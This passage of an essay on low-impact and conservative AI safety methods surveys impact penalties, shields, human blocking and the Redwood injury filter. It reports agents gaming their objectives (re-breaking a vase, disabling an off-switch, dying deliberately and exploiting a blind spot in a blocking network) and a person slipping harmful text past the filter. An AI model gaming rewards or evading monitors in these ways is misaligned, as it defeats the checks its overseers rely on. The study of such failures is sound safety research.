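Dalrymple proposes a more refined comparison to guard against lock-in. The designers take the status quo's distribution of outcomes, discard the outcomes in which the goal fails, and penalise the system for departing from the distribution that remains. Suppose the lake's highest level each year is equally likely to fall in any of ten bands, and the goal is to avoid the top one. A controller that turns every top-band year into a ninth-band year departs from the remaining distribution by about 0.05 bits, on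 a standard measure of how distributions differ. A controller that holds the lake in a single band for ever departs by about 3.2 bits. The penalty therefore discourages control that the goal does not require.

The critic thought this could also do damage. A safety definition leaves out most of what people care about, including some things they want to become more likely. A penalty on departures discourages unexpected benefits as much as unexpected harms. The critic doubted that anybody could build a system that can help people in ways they had not considered but cannot harm them in such ways.

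### A general penalty for changing the world

Earlier research on "low-impact" AI faced these problems too. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give an AI system the goal of maximising $u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at its task, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the impact. To assess impact, they compare the world in which the system is switched on with one in which the signal to switch it on never arrives. They suggest measuring the difference across millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. A plan to take over the world should change some of these quantities, so nobody has to define which changes are bad.

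The designers still have to choose $\mu$. If they start with a very high value, the system does nothing, and they can lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take the system straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may be no value that is both safe and useful, because even the news that the system had acted could change economic policy.

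"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also describes ways to let one chosen effect through. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI system calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each assumes that the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser will miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact and the penalty permits it. People then combine the two coordinates and deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the systems can observe each other.

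Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the task's reward $R$ with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and $\varnothing$ is the choice to do nothing. $Q_i$ is the total reward the agent could still collect if it pursued the auxiliary goal $i$ from then on, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Breaking a vase reduces $Q_i$ for every goal that involves the vase. Gaining power also adds to the penalty, because the formula penalises increases in $Q_i$ as much as decreases.

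Turner and his co-authors tested this in five small grid worlds, with auxiliary goals chosen at random. The full method, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, completed the task without the side effect wherever both were possible, and left its off-switch alone. Small changes to the design caused failures:

- An agent that compared the world with its starting state stopped a pallet that was already moving.
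- An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break.
- An agent that paid only for decreases in $Q_i$ disabled its off-switch, since staying on reduced none of them.

Too large a weight $\lambda$ can also stop the agent from doing its task. Reaching the target earns 1 point but ends the episode, so the agent can pursue no other goal and the fraction in the formula becomes 1. The agent then receives $1-\lambda$, so with $\lambda$ above 1 it never goes to the target. A simpler version without a model left its off-switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, so no setting made that version both safe and useful, as Armstrong and Levinstein had feared.

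### What caution has cost in experiments

Early experiments showed that a system can be cautious with almost no loss of performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a "shield" between a learning agent and its environment. Like the switch in the simplex design, the shield blocks only actions after which a violation might become unavoidable. An algorithm identifies these actions before training, using a safety rule and a rough, conservative model.

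One of their tasks resembles the dam. A tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening it when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could bring 94 litres to 100. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in this task and three others (robots on a grid, a simulated car and an Atari game), and most learned faster. The robots and the car already lost points for crashing, so the shield mainly spared them from having to learn by experience to avoid crashes.

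Shields are still rare in practice, however. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports few applications in reinforcement learning research and identifies only one available tool that builds shields for environments with random outcomes. The paper connects this tool to standard training software.

A shield also needs a written rule. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) relied on a human's judgement instead. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. A neural network trained to imitate the person then took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, the agents caused none and still played well.

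In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was defined as dying on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent had an incentive to die, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the level and score more. An early version of the blocking network failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the network failed to detect the danger.

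The main burden of this method was the human time it took. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the network needed 120 examples of catastrophes, for a total of about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, only one observation in 100,000 would have been a catastrophe, and the same training would have taken about 110 days.

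In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much an extremely cautious filter reduced a language model's usefulness. The model continued short stories, and a second network was trained to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They set this filter to reject a continuation if it scored the chance of injury above about 0.2 per cent. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations and missed 2 of 2,447 harmful ones. Human judges preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered ones 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no loss of quality.

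The filter cost so little because the language model could simply try again. If a filter wrongly rejects a quarter of all harmless options and a system has ten independent ones to choose from, the chance that it loses all ten is about one in a million. But if a plan consists of ten steps that must all pass and have no substitutes, its chance of passing is under 6 per cent. The same filter can therefore be a minor nuisance for a storyteller and paralyse an engineer. (The cell-entry test, for instance, blocks gene therapies that have no harmless substitute.)

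The filter was also less safe than its test results suggested. After publication, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The filter gave the passage a 0.1 per cent chance of describing an injury and let it through. The team later said its first announcement had been too positive.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) measures how much useful work is lost as the limit gets stricter. Its method builds on Turner's penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, raising it after each violation and lowering it after safe actions. In the experiment, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure full of moral choices while five smaller models scored its options. An action counted as a violation only if a less harmful option was available. The table gives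 averages over ten games of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about two fifths without measurably lowering reward. Removing the rest lowered reward by about a third. This suggests that caution sacrifices more reward as violations approach zero, where a catastrophe predicate has to operate. However, results varied widely between games, and a text adventure is a poor model of the economy. Overman and Bayati consider their method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The method learns by adjusting a weight after violations, and nobody could do that after human extinction.

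### Tasks within reach

Dalrymple responds to the objection that a conservative definition would keep a system from doing anything useful mainly by arguing that some valuable tasks are easy enough to specify. His example is the fleet of solar-panel robots, which would have to work without harming animals or irreversibly altering existing structures. The robots can stop at almost any moment without causing harm, and if the rules forbid one site, they can usually work at another. The definition still needs care, because if "animals" includes insects, no robot can drive across a field.

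Balancing a power grid is harder in one respect, because a controller that stops may cause a blackout. But engineers already state the requirement in numbers (in Britain, the frequency should stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz), and the existing control system can serve as a fallback. Engineers also have decades of records on how often the grid fails without the new controller, so the added risk is easier to estimate than for a task nobody has tried.

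Dalrymple argues that a series of such narrow deployments, each with its own agreed specification, could produce world-changing economic growth without giving anyone direct access to a general-purpose system. This seems plausible for work with measurable physical results, though not for chatbots.

A task can also require great ability and still have little impact. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan gave the example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate with no other large-scale effect. This would take very advanced biotechnology, but a strict limit on side effects would not forbid it.

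Dalrymple concedes that tasks like installing solar panels may not end the acute risk period. To end it, a system might have to stop dangerous AI wherever it appears, which would require great ability and a large impact. Dalrymple accepts that the capabilities needed would be dangerous, and wants countries to negotiate the system's objectives.

A penalty for departing from the status quo is poorly suited to stopping hostile AI systems. Dalrymple's status quo is a world in which no powerful AI system acts, so stopping a powerful system would reduce the penalty whether the system was hostile or developing medicines. The designers could exempt systems that human experts have approved, but governments would then have to agree on the list and update it as companies release new models.
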